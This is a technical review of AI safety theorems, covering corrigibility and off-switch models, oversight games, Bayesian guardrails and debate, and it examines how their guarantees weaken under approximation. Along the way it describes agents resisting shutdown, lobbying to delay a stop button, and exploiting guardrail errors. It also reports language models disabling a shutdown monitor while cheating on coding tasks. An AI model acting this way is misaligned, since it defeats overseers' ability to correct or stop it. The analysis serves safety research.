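Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, apply a risk limit while a language model is in use. For each prompt, they take a list of possible answers and a safe fallback, such as a refusal, and score every answer for helpfulness and risk. A linear program then chooses the probability $\pi_i$ of giving each answer:

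$$\text{maximize }\sum_i\pi_iM_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\pi_i\Delta_i\le T,$$

where $M_i$ and $\Delta_i$ are the extra helpfulness and extra risk compared with the fallback, and $T$ is the risk budget. If the program has no solution, the system gives the fallback.

If every risk score is off by at most $\varepsilon$, enforcing a limit of $T-2\varepsilon$ on the estimated risks keeps the true average risk within $T$. The factor is 2 because each $\Delta_i$ is the difference between two scores. With $T=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the enforced limit is 0.06.

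This theorem again needs a worst-case bound, but only over the answers on the list and the fallback, not over every possible answer.

The guarantee also covers only the average over the random choice. Suppose an answer has an estimated extra risk of 0.1, and the program gives it 60% of the time and a refusal otherwise. The estimated average is 0.06, as required. For reproducible results, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh suggest that one can always give the most probable answer instead of choosing at random. The true extra risk could then be 0.12 above the refusal's estimated level plus a further error of 0.02, or more simply

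$$0.1+2\times0.02=0.14,$$

which exceeds the budget.

When a separate safety classifier supplied the risk scores, the method chose a safe response to 419 of 440 unsafe requests, compared with 338 for the best filter with a fixed risk threshold. Results were less consistent when the language models scored the risks themselves. With LLaMA-2-7B, the method complied with 5.1% of unsafe requests, compared with 27.2% for the best alternative. With the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, it complied with 41.5%, compared with 22.0% for the best alternative. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh attribute this worse result to poorly calibrated risk scores.

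## Does an almost optimal agent still accept shutdown?

Learned objectives contain mistakes, so developers want to be able to correct an agent or switch it off when they find a mistake. An agent is *corrigible* if it doesn't resist correction or shutdown. Almost any objective gives an agent a reason to resist. For example, an agent that gets reward for fetching coffee gets none after somebody switches it off.

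Soares and colleagues listed the standard criteria in 2015. The agent should shut down when asked, should neither prevent nor provoke the request, should build only agents that also obey such requests, and should otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. Several later papers prove that an exactly optimal agent meets most or all of these criteria. How far these results extend to an almost optimal agent depends on how much the agent loses by disobeying.

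### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the simplest model, the *off-switch game*, in 2017. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. The robot wants what the human wants but isn't sure what that is. Suppose the action is worth 10 to the human with 60% probability and −10 otherwise, and the human knows which. On average, acting is worth $0.6\times10-0.4\times10=2$, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth $0.6\times10=6$, because the human allows the action only when it is good.

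Waiting is better than acting only because the human can prevent harm, so its advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good. If the robot is 99% sure, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9, and an error of just over 0.05 in each estimate can reverse the choice. Human mistakes can also reverse it. If the human gives the wrong answer 2% of the time, waiting is worth only 9.7, so even an exact maximizer acts. Hudson (2026) adds in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the argument works only for a robot that already maximizes the human's utility, which nobody knows how to build.

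### Indifference depends on a tie

Another approach is to make the agent indifferent to its off switch. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that runs a car factory. Each petrol car earns 2 before people press a stop button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. The agent can divert some of its capacity to lobbying, and it does so to delay the press. The paper then varies the reward for electric cars after the press. With a reward of 1.5, the agent still delayed the press, and with 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one. Of the seven values tested, only a reward of 2 stopped the lobbying.

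To avoid guessing this value in advance, Holtman adds a correction to the reward at the moment of the press. The correction gives the agent what it could have earned without the press, minus what it can still earn afterwards. The simulations cover only a few toy worlds, but Holtman also proves that an agent with this correction is corrigible in a broad range of worlds. The proof requires the outcomes with and without the press to balance exactly. When Holtman applied only 90% of the correction in a related simulation, the agent lobbied again. In a few runs of an early version of the simulator, rounding errors alone delayed the press by one step.

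Even with the full correction, the agent is exactly indifferent to pressing or disabling the button. It left the button alone when tampering lowered one step's production by 1%, but pressed or disabled it when doing so raised production by 1%. Holtman therefore recommends building the button so that tampering with it takes substantial resources, which makes tampering clearly worse for the agent than leaving the button alone.

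### Five scores instead of one

Nayebi builds margins into the objective. In this version of the off-switch game, the assistant also sends the human a message, and neither of them sees everything that matters. The assistant receives five scores:

- $U_1$, deference, is 1 for waiting and −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
- $U_2$, switch access, falls below zero if the assistant makes the off switch less likely to work.
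- $U_3$, truthfulness, is 1 if every statement in the message is true and −1 otherwise.
- $U_4$, caution, is between −1 and 0 and penalizes changes to what could be achieved for a range of other goals.
- $U_5$, usefulness, is the ordinary task reward, between $-B$ and $B$.

The assistant maximizes $\alpha_1U_1+\dots+\alpha_5U_5$, with weights that decrease from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$. Theorem 1 states that every optimal policy waits, tells the truth and avoids any caution penalty if three margins are positive:

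$$\Delta_1=2\alpha_1-2\alpha_3-\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5,\qquad \Delta_2=2\alpha_3-\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5,\qquad \Delta_3=|c_{\min}|\,\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5.$$

The first margin comes from comparing an assistant that acts at once with one that waits. Waiting raises the deference term by $2\alpha_1$. At worst, it lowers the truthfulness term by $2\alpha_3$, the caution term by $\alpha_4$ and the task term by $2B\alpha_5$. If the gain minus these losses is positive, a policy that ever acts at once can't be optimal. The other two margins come from replacing a lie with a true statement and a high-impact message with a harmless one.

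The third margin works only if $c_{\min}$ is the mildest nonzero penalty that $U_4$ can give. If $c_{\min}$ is −1, the penalty is always either 0 or −1. If it is −0.1, the task reward must be ten times smaller than in the −1 case for the theorem to apply.

The second score, $U_2$, has no effect because it is always zero as Nayebi defines it. The off switch counts as working if the human's command leads to a shutdown state, and the definition of a shutdown state includes every state that this command can lead to. Theorem 1 still holds because the deference score is enough to make the assistant wait.

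### What an error costs in one round

Theorem 2 covers approximate assistants. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ be the largest error in the learned weighted sum, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ be how far the policy's expected utility falls below the best possible. The probability that the assistant fails to wait, lies or incurs a caution penalty is then at most

$$C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}),\qquad C=\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}.$$

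Take $\alpha_1=4$, $\alpha_2=2$, $\alpha_3=1.5$, $\alpha_4=1$, $B\alpha_5=0.1$ and $c_{\min}=-1$. The margins are 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8, so $C$ is about 2.07. If the expression in brackets is 0.01, the assistant fails at most 2.1% of the time.

A tighter bound is $P\le\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}/\Delta_1$, where $P$ is the probability that the assistant acts at once. Switching to waiting would gain at least $P\Delta_1$, and no change of policy can gain more than $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$. Because Nayebi measures $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ on the true utility, this bound doesn't depend on the model error.

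In practice, developers can measure suboptimality only on the learned utility. The true values of the two policies can each differ from their learned values by $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$, so the possible true gain is at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+2\varepsilon_{\text{model}}.$$

If both errors are 0.002, the published formula allows 2.1% failure and this one allows 1.2%.

A more serious problem is that Nayebi's abstract says learning each score to a given mean-squared error is enough, but the theorem assumes a bound on the worst-case error. As in the chatbot example, the average error can be tiny even when the error in a rare case is huge.

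The weights also multiply the errors of the individual scores. With $B=1$ and every score off by up to 0.001, the weighted sum can be off by 0.0086. Even with perfect optimization of the true utility, Theorem 2 then allows 7% failure. Raising the weight on deference from 4 to 40 lowers the bound on failing to wait from 0.9% to 0.24%, but raises the bound on all failures to 32%, because a small error in the deference score can then outweigh the whole caution score.

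### What changes over several rounds

When the assistant plays many rounds, waiting now can affect every later reward. Theorem 3 allows for this by assuming the worst. The total reward in any round is at most $B_{\max}=\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5$ in size, so the later rewards can change by at most

$$\varepsilon_0=\frac{2B_{\max}\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

measured from the current round. Each of the three margins must exceed $\varepsilon_0$.

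Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for every $\gamma$ below 1/3 when $c_{\min}=-1$. This treats $\alpha_4$ as if it could grow on its own, but the first three weights must stay above it. The true limit follows in three steps:

1. The third margin is less than $\alpha_4$, so $\alpha_4>\varepsilon_0$. Therefore $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ also exceed $\varepsilon_0$.
2. The first margin exceeds $\varepsilon_0$ only if $\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+\tfrac12\varepsilon_0$, which is more than $2\varepsilon_0$.
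3. Adding the weights gives $B_{\max}>5\varepsilon_0=10B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so $\gamma<1/11$.

At this limit, a reward two rounds away counts less than 1% as much as an immediate one. (The estimate of $B_{\max}$ is slightly pessimistic because $U_2$ and $U_4$ are never positive. Allowing for this raises the limit only to 1/9.)

Even when the theorem applies, it tolerates very little error. The bound on the probability of any failure in $T$ rounds is

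$$\Big(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+\frac{4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}}{1-\gamma}\Big)\sum_{j=1}^3\frac1{\Delta_j-\varepsilon_0}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-t}.$$

With $\alpha_1=2$, $\alpha_2=1.1$, $\alpha_3=1.05$, $\alpha_4=1$, $B\alpha_5=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.05$, the first sum is about 7.1. Over five rounds, the second is $1+20+400+8{,}000+160{,}000=168{,}421$. Keeping the failure probability below 1% requires a total error of about $8\times10^{-9}$, which is smaller than the rounding error of single precision. The second sum is so large because the penalty for a failure in the fifth round is only $0.05^4$ times the penalty for one in the first, so a policy can fail late and still be almost optimal.

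The published proof also contains a minor error. It first subtracts $\varepsilon_0$ in full and later multiplies it by the probability of failure. The second version is right because the two policies being compared differ only when a failure occurs, so the formula is still correct.

Theorem 3 gives two further guarantees, both weak. One concerns a meter of lost human control that runs from 0 to 1. If no failure occurs, the probability that the meter passes a level $\lambda$ over $T$ rounds is at most $e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}$. For levels close to 1, the bound is about 90% over five rounds and 99.95% over a thousand. It is loose because the proof allows the meter to move across its whole range in a single round. If no round could move it by more than 0.01, the same inequality would give a bound of 0.7% over a thousand rounds.

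The other guarantee is that humans are better off with the assistant than if they had shut it down at the start. The error it allows is proportional to $g-B$, where $g$ is the lowest expected task reward when nothing fails. No task reward exceeds $B$, so the allowed error is never positive. This is because the proof assumes that immediate shutdown could be worth as much as $B$ in every round. If designers knew that shutdown was worth at most some $v$ below $g$, they could replace $g-B$ with $g-v$, and the theorem would allow some error.

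### Clipping the right reward

For larger $\gamma$, Nayebi recommends clipping rewards at fixed upper and lower limits, but doesn't work out the details. Clipping the total reward to an interval of width $w$ doesn't help enough, because no margin can then exceed $w$, while the later rewards can still change by $w\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The proof therefore works only if $\gamma$ is below 1/2.

A patient assistant may also have an incentive to avoid shutdown. The deference score is 0 when the assistant makes none of its three moves, which seems to include every round after a shutdown. Suppose the human would switch the assistant off if it waited in the first round but would approve its actions in the next four. With $\alpha_1=4$ and $\gamma=0.99$, waiting in the first round earns 4 for deference and then nothing. Acting in the first round earns −4, but waiting in the next four earns 15.6, for a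 total of 11.6. The other scores are too small to reverse this, so an exact maximizer doesn't wait in the first round.

Designers could avoid both problems by scoring every round after a shutdown as perfectly safe, and by clipping only the task reward. Suppose the assistant fails for the first time in some round. Compare it with a policy that makes the same choices up to that round but a safe choice then and in every later round. The safe policy gains at least $m$ in that round, where $m$ is the smallest of $2\alpha_1$, $2\alpha_3$ and $|c_{\min}|\alpha_4$. It can't lose any safety score later, because its scores are already as high as possible. It can lose only task reward, up to a total of $2B\alpha_5/(1-\gamma)$. If the assistant is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on the true objective, its probability of failing within $T$ rounds is therefore at most

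$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{T-1}\big(m-2B\alpha_5/(1-\gamma)\big)}.$$

Like Nayebi's proof, this assumes that a safe choice is always available. With $\gamma=0.99$, $m=1$ and $B\alpha_5=0.0025$, the bound over five rounds is about $2.1\varepsilon$, so an error of 0.01 allows a failure rate of up to 2.1%. This is a large improvement, but the assistant may become much less useful. The task reward can vary by only about 0.025 over five rounds, so the assistant could lose 40% of that range with the same error. Long tasks are still difficult, since the bound over a thousand rounds is about $46{,}000\varepsilon$. It grows this much because any $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks the penalty for late failures.

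None of this helps if an attacker overwrites the assistant's scores. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether it will ever misbehave, and proposes checking a limited number of steps instead. The check simulates the agent repeatedly, adds random noise to protect privacy, and declares the agent safe if the estimated share of runs with a violation is below a quarter. An agent that misbehaves in 10% of runs would normally pass, even though Nayebi defines a safe agent as one that has zero probability of violating the rules.

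### A large penalty for violations

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) penalizes unsafe actions instead of rewarding deference. At each step, an agent either acts on its own or asks, while a human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can replace or stop an action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Both receive the same reward, which falls by $\lambda$ for each unsafe action, $c_{\text{ask}}$ for each question and $c_{\text{over}}$ for each step of oversight.

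They assume that a policy which is not perfectly safe has at least some probability $\eta$ of ever taking an unsafe action. Their theorem states that every exact maximizer is then perfectly safe if

$$\lambda>\frac{c_{\text{ask}}+c_{\text{over}}}{(1-\gamma)\,\eta}.$$

The proof compares two losses. A safe policy loses at most $(c_{\text{ask}}+c_{\text{over}})/(1-\gamma)$, even if the agent asks and the human oversees at every step. An unsafe policy supposedly loses at least $\lambda\eta$.

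This extends easily to almost optimal policies. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best loses at most $\varepsilon$ more than the safe policy, so it must be safe if $\lambda\eta$ exceeds both amounts together:

$$\lambda>\frac{c_{\text{ask}}+c_{\text{over}}}{(1-\gamma)\,\eta}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}.$$

If each cost is 0.1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\eta$ is 0.5, the penalty must be above 40 for an exact maximizer. To cover every policy within 1 of the best, it must be above 42.

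But the proof leaves out the discount on late violations. Suppose that asking once at the start, with the human overseeing, puts the agent on a safe path, and that otherwise the agent is certain to take one unsafe action 500 steps later. For policies that don't randomize, $\eta$ is 1 and the theorem requires a penalty above 20. With a penalty of 25, the discounted penalty for the violation is only $25\times0.99^{500}\approx0.16$, less than the 0.2 subtracted for asking and overseeing. The exact maximizer therefore doesn't ask, and the violation occurs.

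The theorem can be repaired if every unsafe policy has a probability of at least $\eta$ of committing a violation within the first $H$ steps. The required penalty must then be divided by $\gamma^H$, which raises it from 42 to about 115 for $H=100$.

Policies that randomize cause another difficulty. An agent might skip a necessary question once in a million tasks. It isn't perfectly safe, but its probability of a violation can be as low as one in a million, and a smaller chance of skipping makes it lower still. No positive $\eta$ covers all such policies. This doesn't matter for exact maximizers, which randomize only between equally good choices, but almost optimal policies can include these rare mistakes. For them, a large penalty can only limit the probability of a violation within $H$ steps, to at most

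$$\frac{(c_{\text{ask}}+c_{\text{over}})/(1-\gamma)+\varepsilon}{\lambda\,\gamma^H}.$$

With the same costs, $\varepsilon=1$, $H=100$ and a penalty of 10,000, this is about 0.6%.

Overman and Bayati also consider an agent and a human whose rewards are only approximately the same. If the two rewards each differ from a common reward by at most $\kappa$ per step, then when the agent benefits by switching from asking to acting, the human can lose at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\kappa=0.01$, the human can lose up to 4.

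In one experiment, two language models with 30 billion parameters were trained to play the agent and the human on simulated tasks such as granting party guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked the human at 99.4% of the risky decisions, and the simulated human oversaw 99.8%. At safe steps, these rates fell to 3.9% and 2.7%. The models learned when to cooperate, but up to 0.8% of the risky decisions still went ahead without effective oversight.

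### A bonus for accepting updates

Hudson's method, the *corrigibility transformation*, applies to almost any existing goal. It covers changes to the goal as well as shutdown, and calls both updates. First, the agent gains the ability to refuse updates at no cost, so it has no reason to spend effort preventing them in other ways. Its reward for each action $a$ then becomes

$$Q(s,a,\text{refuse})+\delta\cdot[\text{the agent accepts updates}],$$

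where $Q$ is the total reward that the agent would expect under its original goal if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and refused any update during that action. The agent receives this value whether or not it refuses, plus a bonus $\delta$ if it accepts. Later rewards don't count, because $Q$ already includes the future.

For example, suppose an agent can walk directly to a target, past a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, or first detour to a button that disables the tile. Walking directly is best under both the original goal and the new one, but the best response to a request changes from refusing to accepting. The new goal gives the agent no reason to provoke a request, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept, even if no request comes.

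Hudson's theorems cover only exactly optimal policies. Under them, the set of optimal actions stays the same when updates can no longer change the agent's goal, and the transformed goal does not reduce performance before an update arrives. For imperfectly trained agents, Hudson argues that training on these rewards is still likely to produce corrigible behaviour, but gives no bound.

Part of a bound follows from the fact that, for any action, refusing updates earns exactly $\delta$ less than accepting them. If the agent's choice in a given state falls short of the best one by less than $\delta$, it must therefore accept. Designers can make $\delta$ as large as they like, since it doesn't change which action is best. An average shortfall below $\delta$ isn't enough, because the agent could still refuse in a rarely visited state.

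The bonus doesn't stop an almost optimal agent from preventing the request. The agent gets $\delta$ whether it walks directly or presses the button first, so only the reward lost by taking the detour discourages it from pressing the button. Suppose the target is worth 32, $\gamma$ is 0.95, and the direct route takes 10 steps while the detour takes 12. The two routes are worth about 19.2 and 17.3, so errors of more than 0.94 in each estimate can make the agent press the button. If the button lies on the direct route and pressing it loses no reward, even an exact maximizer may press it. Hudson therefore advises developers to ensure that every way of disrupting updates loses the agent at least a little reward.

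$Q$ may also be hard to learn accurately, because it predicts what happens when the agent refuses updates, and training teaches the agent to accept them. Hudson suggests letting some accepted updates fail during early training so that the agent still sees what refusal leads to.

In a small simulated world, the agent received a shutdown request 90% of the time when it crossed a certain tile. After 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% of tests in one version of this world and 92% in another. Agents trained by four other methods accepted it less than 10% of the time.

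Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, with a monitor that would shut them down if it caught them. When the prompt gave them the goal of passing without getting caught, they disabled the monitor in 73% of cases. With a prompt that described the transformed goal, this fell to 1%. However, the second prompt included an instruction to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling" it, so the result may show only that the models usually follow a direct instruction.

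## Do guarantees for Bayesian guardrails and debate survive approximation?

Developers who can't be sure that an agent will accept shutdown can put a separate check between the agent and the world to block dangerous actions. The check has to estimate how dangerous an action is even though nobody knows exactly how the world works. One way to do this is *Bayesian inference*, which gives every hypothesis about the world a probability and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Another approach is to have two AI systems debate whether an answer is right, with a human as judge. Both approaches have safety theorems that depend on probabilities real systems can only approximate.

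### Blocking an action that any plausible theory calls dangerous

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that uses many theories of how the world produces its data. Each theory has a *prior* weight, its probability before any data, and a *posterior* weight, its probability afterwards. The guardrail ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It blocks an action if any remaining theory predicts too high a probability of harm.

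Suppose the limit is 5%, $\alpha$ is 0.05, and there are four theories:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.30 | 1% |
| C | 0.08 | 40% |
| D | 0.02 | 0% |

The weighted average is 3.6%, so a guardrail based on the average would allow the action. Theory C stays on the list because its weight of 0.08 is above the minimum of $0.05\times0.98=0.049$, so the guardrail blocks the action.

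The theorem assumes that the true theory is among those considered and has some prior weight $P$ above zero. With a probability of at least

$$1-\frac{\alpha}{P},$$

the guardrail's estimate is then at least as high as the true probability of harm, for every action at every time. With $\alpha=0.001$ and $P=0.01$, this is 0.9.

The proof tracks the inverse of the true theory's posterior weight. If the data come from that theory, this inverse never rises on average, so Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever grows tenfold to one in ten. A true theory whose weight starts at 0.01 therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever falling below 0.001, and it stays on the list as long as it doesn't.

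A simpler version of the theorem applies to independent observations from a fixed distribution. After enough data, the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm predicts at least as much harm as the true theory. But the theorem doesn't bound how much data is needed, and an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns doesn't produce this kind of data.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known list of ten zeros and ones, and the machine has a hidden list of the same kind. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both lists have a 1. The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold, so the arms with the highest average reward are also the most dangerous. The guardrail rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was close to 0 and rarely rejected any when $\alpha$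 was close to 1, where explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories.

There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at first, so the bound guarantees nothing unless $\alpha$ is below about 0.001. For larger values, the estimates were still high enough far more often than the bound requires, but mostly for fairly safe actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated that probability when $\alpha$ was large.

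Even a correct guardrail limits only the risk of each action. If each action independently has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is 93%.

### When the true theory drops off the list

A computer can calculate the posterior exactly when there are only 1,024 theories, but not for theories about the real world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list the effect of approximation error as an open problem.

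Suppose an approximation halves theory C's weight to 0.04 and divides the other half between A and B. C falls below the 0.049 cutoff, so it drops off the list. The average prediction falls from 3.6% to 2.0%, but the highest prediction on the list falls from 40% to 1%. The guardrail therefore allows the action, which has a 40% chance of causing harm if C is true.

The theorem can absorb such errors if they have a known limit. Suppose the approximate weights add up to 1 and the true theory's weight is never too low by more than a factor $c$. The true theory then stays on the list as long as its exact weight is at least $c\alpha$, so the guarantee becomes

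$$1-\frac{c\,\alpha}{P}.$$

In the example with $\alpha=0.001$ and $P=0.01$, the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8 for $c=2$ and to zero for $c=10$. Dividing $\alpha$ by $c$ restores the original probability but makes the list longer and blocks more actions. If the weights are calculated separately and each can be off by a factor $c$ in either direction, $\alpha$ must be divided by $c^2$, because the true theory's weight may be too low while its rivals' weights are too high.

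A fixed $c$ is a strong assumption, though. A theory's weight is its prior multiplied by the probability it gave to each observation. If a program underestimates each of these probabilities by 1% for the true theory but computes them correctly for the other theories, then after a thousand observations the true theory's weight relative to the others is too low by a factor of about 23,000.

The usual training objectives don't limit $c$ either. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest amortized inference, which trains a neural network to output posterior probabilities directly. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) explains that this gives the exact posterior if training converges perfectly. Many other methods minimize a KL divergence between the approximation and the posterior. In its most common form, dropping a theory of weight 0.01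 raises the divergence by only 0.01. *IV-ICL* (2026), a method for estimating causal effects, uses the reverse form, which becomes infinite if the approximation drops a theory. But reducing the same theory's weight tenfold raises the divergence by only 0.014.

The guardrail also has to search its list for the theory that predicts the most harm. A search that stops early can miss that theory and return one that predicts less harm, so its errors always make an action look safer. The agent proposing the actions may also learn to exploit the guardrail's errors, just as a policy exploits errors in a learned reward.

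Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, study a predictor that only approximates the posterior. They want to exclude a predictor that systematically underestimates harm in order to bring some outcome about. They therefore require that training never reward a predictor for the effects of its predictions on the world. Their theorem compares predictors with about the same training loss:

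$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor})\;\le\;C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training raises the share at most a thousandfold, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

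The inequality is simple algebra, so the safety case depends on the arguments that both factors are small. The main argument is that a serious disaster would require many coordinated underestimates, which are unlikely to arise by accident. This is plausible for an elaborate plot, but Bengio, Richardson and colleagues exclude harm from honest mistakes due to limited data or computing power. Theory C dropping off the list is such a mistake. For these mistakes, they recommend safety margins and withholding predictions when the error may be large, which again requires knowing how large it may be.

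### An agent with too much to lose

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* builds the caution into the agent itself. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is very large. An agent used to good rewards therefore risks losing far more than it could gain by trying something new. Whenever the best value it expects falls to $-1$ or below, a trusted mentor, such as a human operator, takes over. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so the agent can learn from them.

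The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that a short computer program can recognize. If $L$ is large enough, the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does. The proof has four steps:

1. Some of the computable theories in the universal prior behave exactly like the real world until $E$ first happens and then pay $-L$ forever.
2. The data can't count against these disaster theories before $E$ happens. Their combined probability $p$ therefore stays above a limit that depends only on the length of the program for $E$. If the full description takes 20 bits, $p$ is at least $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million.
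3. Once $E$ happens, the agent's expected value is at most $1-(L+1)\,p$. With $L$ at about 2.1 million, this is $-1$.
4. The agent acts only if its best action is worth more than $-1$, so it never chooses an action that completes $E$.

The second step works only if the disaster theories keep their full weight. If an approximation halves $p$, the limit in the third step rises from $-1$ to 0, and the mentor need not take over. The protection is also lost if a neural network assigns zero probability to a one-in-a-million possibility.

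The third and fourth steps need exact values and an exactly optimal choice. If every value estimate is off by at most $e$, the designer can restore the guarantee by having the mentor take over at $-1+e$ instead of $-1$. But no value can exceed 1, so $e$ must be below 2 or the agent will hardly ever act. An error in the probability of disaster is multiplied by $L+1$ when it is converted to an error in value. With $L$ at 2.1 million, the agent's estimate of that probability must be accurate to within about one in a million.

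A large $L$ also makes the agent rely on a mentor for longer. The expected number of steps at which low values cause the agent to call a mentor is at most $\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac1w$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the real environment. With the same $L$, $\gamma=0.99$ and a real environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is about 145 billion steps. The true number may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

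### Debating without finding the flaw

Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 to supervise systems whose work is too complex for people to check. One AI gives an answer and breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other picks a claim to attack, and the two repeat these steps until the disputed claim is simple enough for a human to judge.

A dishonest debater can make an argument whose flaw is easy to detect but hard to locate. Suppose it claims that a huge number is prime when the number is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly on an ordinary computer. The honest debater therefore knows that at least one of the ten claims is false but can't tell which.

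*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the second debater's job. The *prover* still answers the question and breaks it into claims. The *estimator* only gives a probability for each combination of true and false claims. The prover must then choose a claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can say that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to be the one. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it can't take advantage of the estimator's uncertainty.

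The debate continues for $d$ rounds and ends with a human judgment. Two results describe the prover's expected payoff, where $\rho$ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts:

- **Completeness:** an honest prover earns at least $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$ against any estimator, provided that it can answer every claim it makes and its argument is stable enough.
- **Soundness:** for every prover there is an estimator that holds its average payoff to at most $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$ times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small error $\eta$.

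Soundness doesn't require a stable argument. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it, so the system becomes less useful but doesn't accept more falsehoods.

### Stability is a bounded condition number

Suppose each part of an argument is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, and the errors may be related in any way. The argument is $\rho$-stable if

$$\Pr(\text{the conclusion changes})\;\le\;\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

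This makes $\rho$ a condition number for the argument. (An earlier preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. Three of the present authors found and corrected the error.)

When all the parts count equally, $\rho$ is the number of parts that support the conclusion divided by the number that must fail to overturn it:

| Argument | Supporting parts | Failures that overturn it | $\rho$ |
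|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps that must all hold | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Majority of 99 studies, 50 in favour | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Majority of 99 studies, 66 in favour | 66 | 17 | about 4 |
| More than half of 100 tests, all passed | 100 | 50 | 2 |

The first and last rows can be compared by assuming that each part is 99% likely to be right. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 100 steps in the chain hold is only $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$. If the errors never coincide, the chain is certain to contain one, so its conclusion can't be relied on. For the 100 tests, the expected number of wrong results is one, so the probability that 50 or more are wrong is at most 2%, however the errors are related.

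Breaking a long chain into shorter pieces doesn't reduce the total sensitivity. A claim that two halves are both correct has $\rho=2$, and covering 128 steps takes seven rounds of halving, so the sensitivities multiply to $2^7=128$, the same as for a single chain of 128 steps.

### Do important claims have stable arguments?

Many safety claims look like the first row. A program is free of exploitable bugs only if every part of it is, and a mathematical proof fails if one step fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could require computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and keep debate for questions with many pieces of uncertain evidence, such as whether a drug works. Some important claims probably don't fit either type. For example, the claim that a large piece of software contains no backdoor is false if any part contains one, but much of the evidence for the claim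 is a matter of judgment.

However, a true claim needs only one stable argument, which may look very different from the obvious one. To show that a number is prime, one can claim that each of a thousand ranges contains no factor, which gives $\rho=1{,}000$. The quick test from the earlier example instead checks the number against many bases. A prime passes for every base, while an odd composite number passes for at most a quarter of them, so a majority vote over the bases gives the right answer with $\rho=2$. Nobody knows how often an unstable argument for a less formal claim can be replaced with a stable one.

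*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the dependence on $\rho$ is unavoidable if a protocol can only put questions to the human and use the answers. If every breakdown in the argument has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and each final question is different, reliably checking the argument takes a number of human judgments proportional to $\rho^d$. Complexity theorists know much more powerful protocols, but these would require something like reading the code that produces the human's judgments.

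### Does training reach the equilibrium?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a result for approximately optimal debaters in a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, where the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can. If both are within $\epsilon/\rho^{\,d+1}$ of optimal, the prover answers more than a fraction $1-5\epsilon$ of the questions correctly. With $\epsilon=0.01$, $\rho=4$ and $d=5$, the prover answers more than 95% correctly if both debaters are within 0.0000024 of their best payoffs, on a scale where a single judgment can be worth 1. The prover must also have a stable argument that it fully understands for all but about two questions in a million. With $\rho=100$, the payoff tolerance shrinks to $10^{-14}$.

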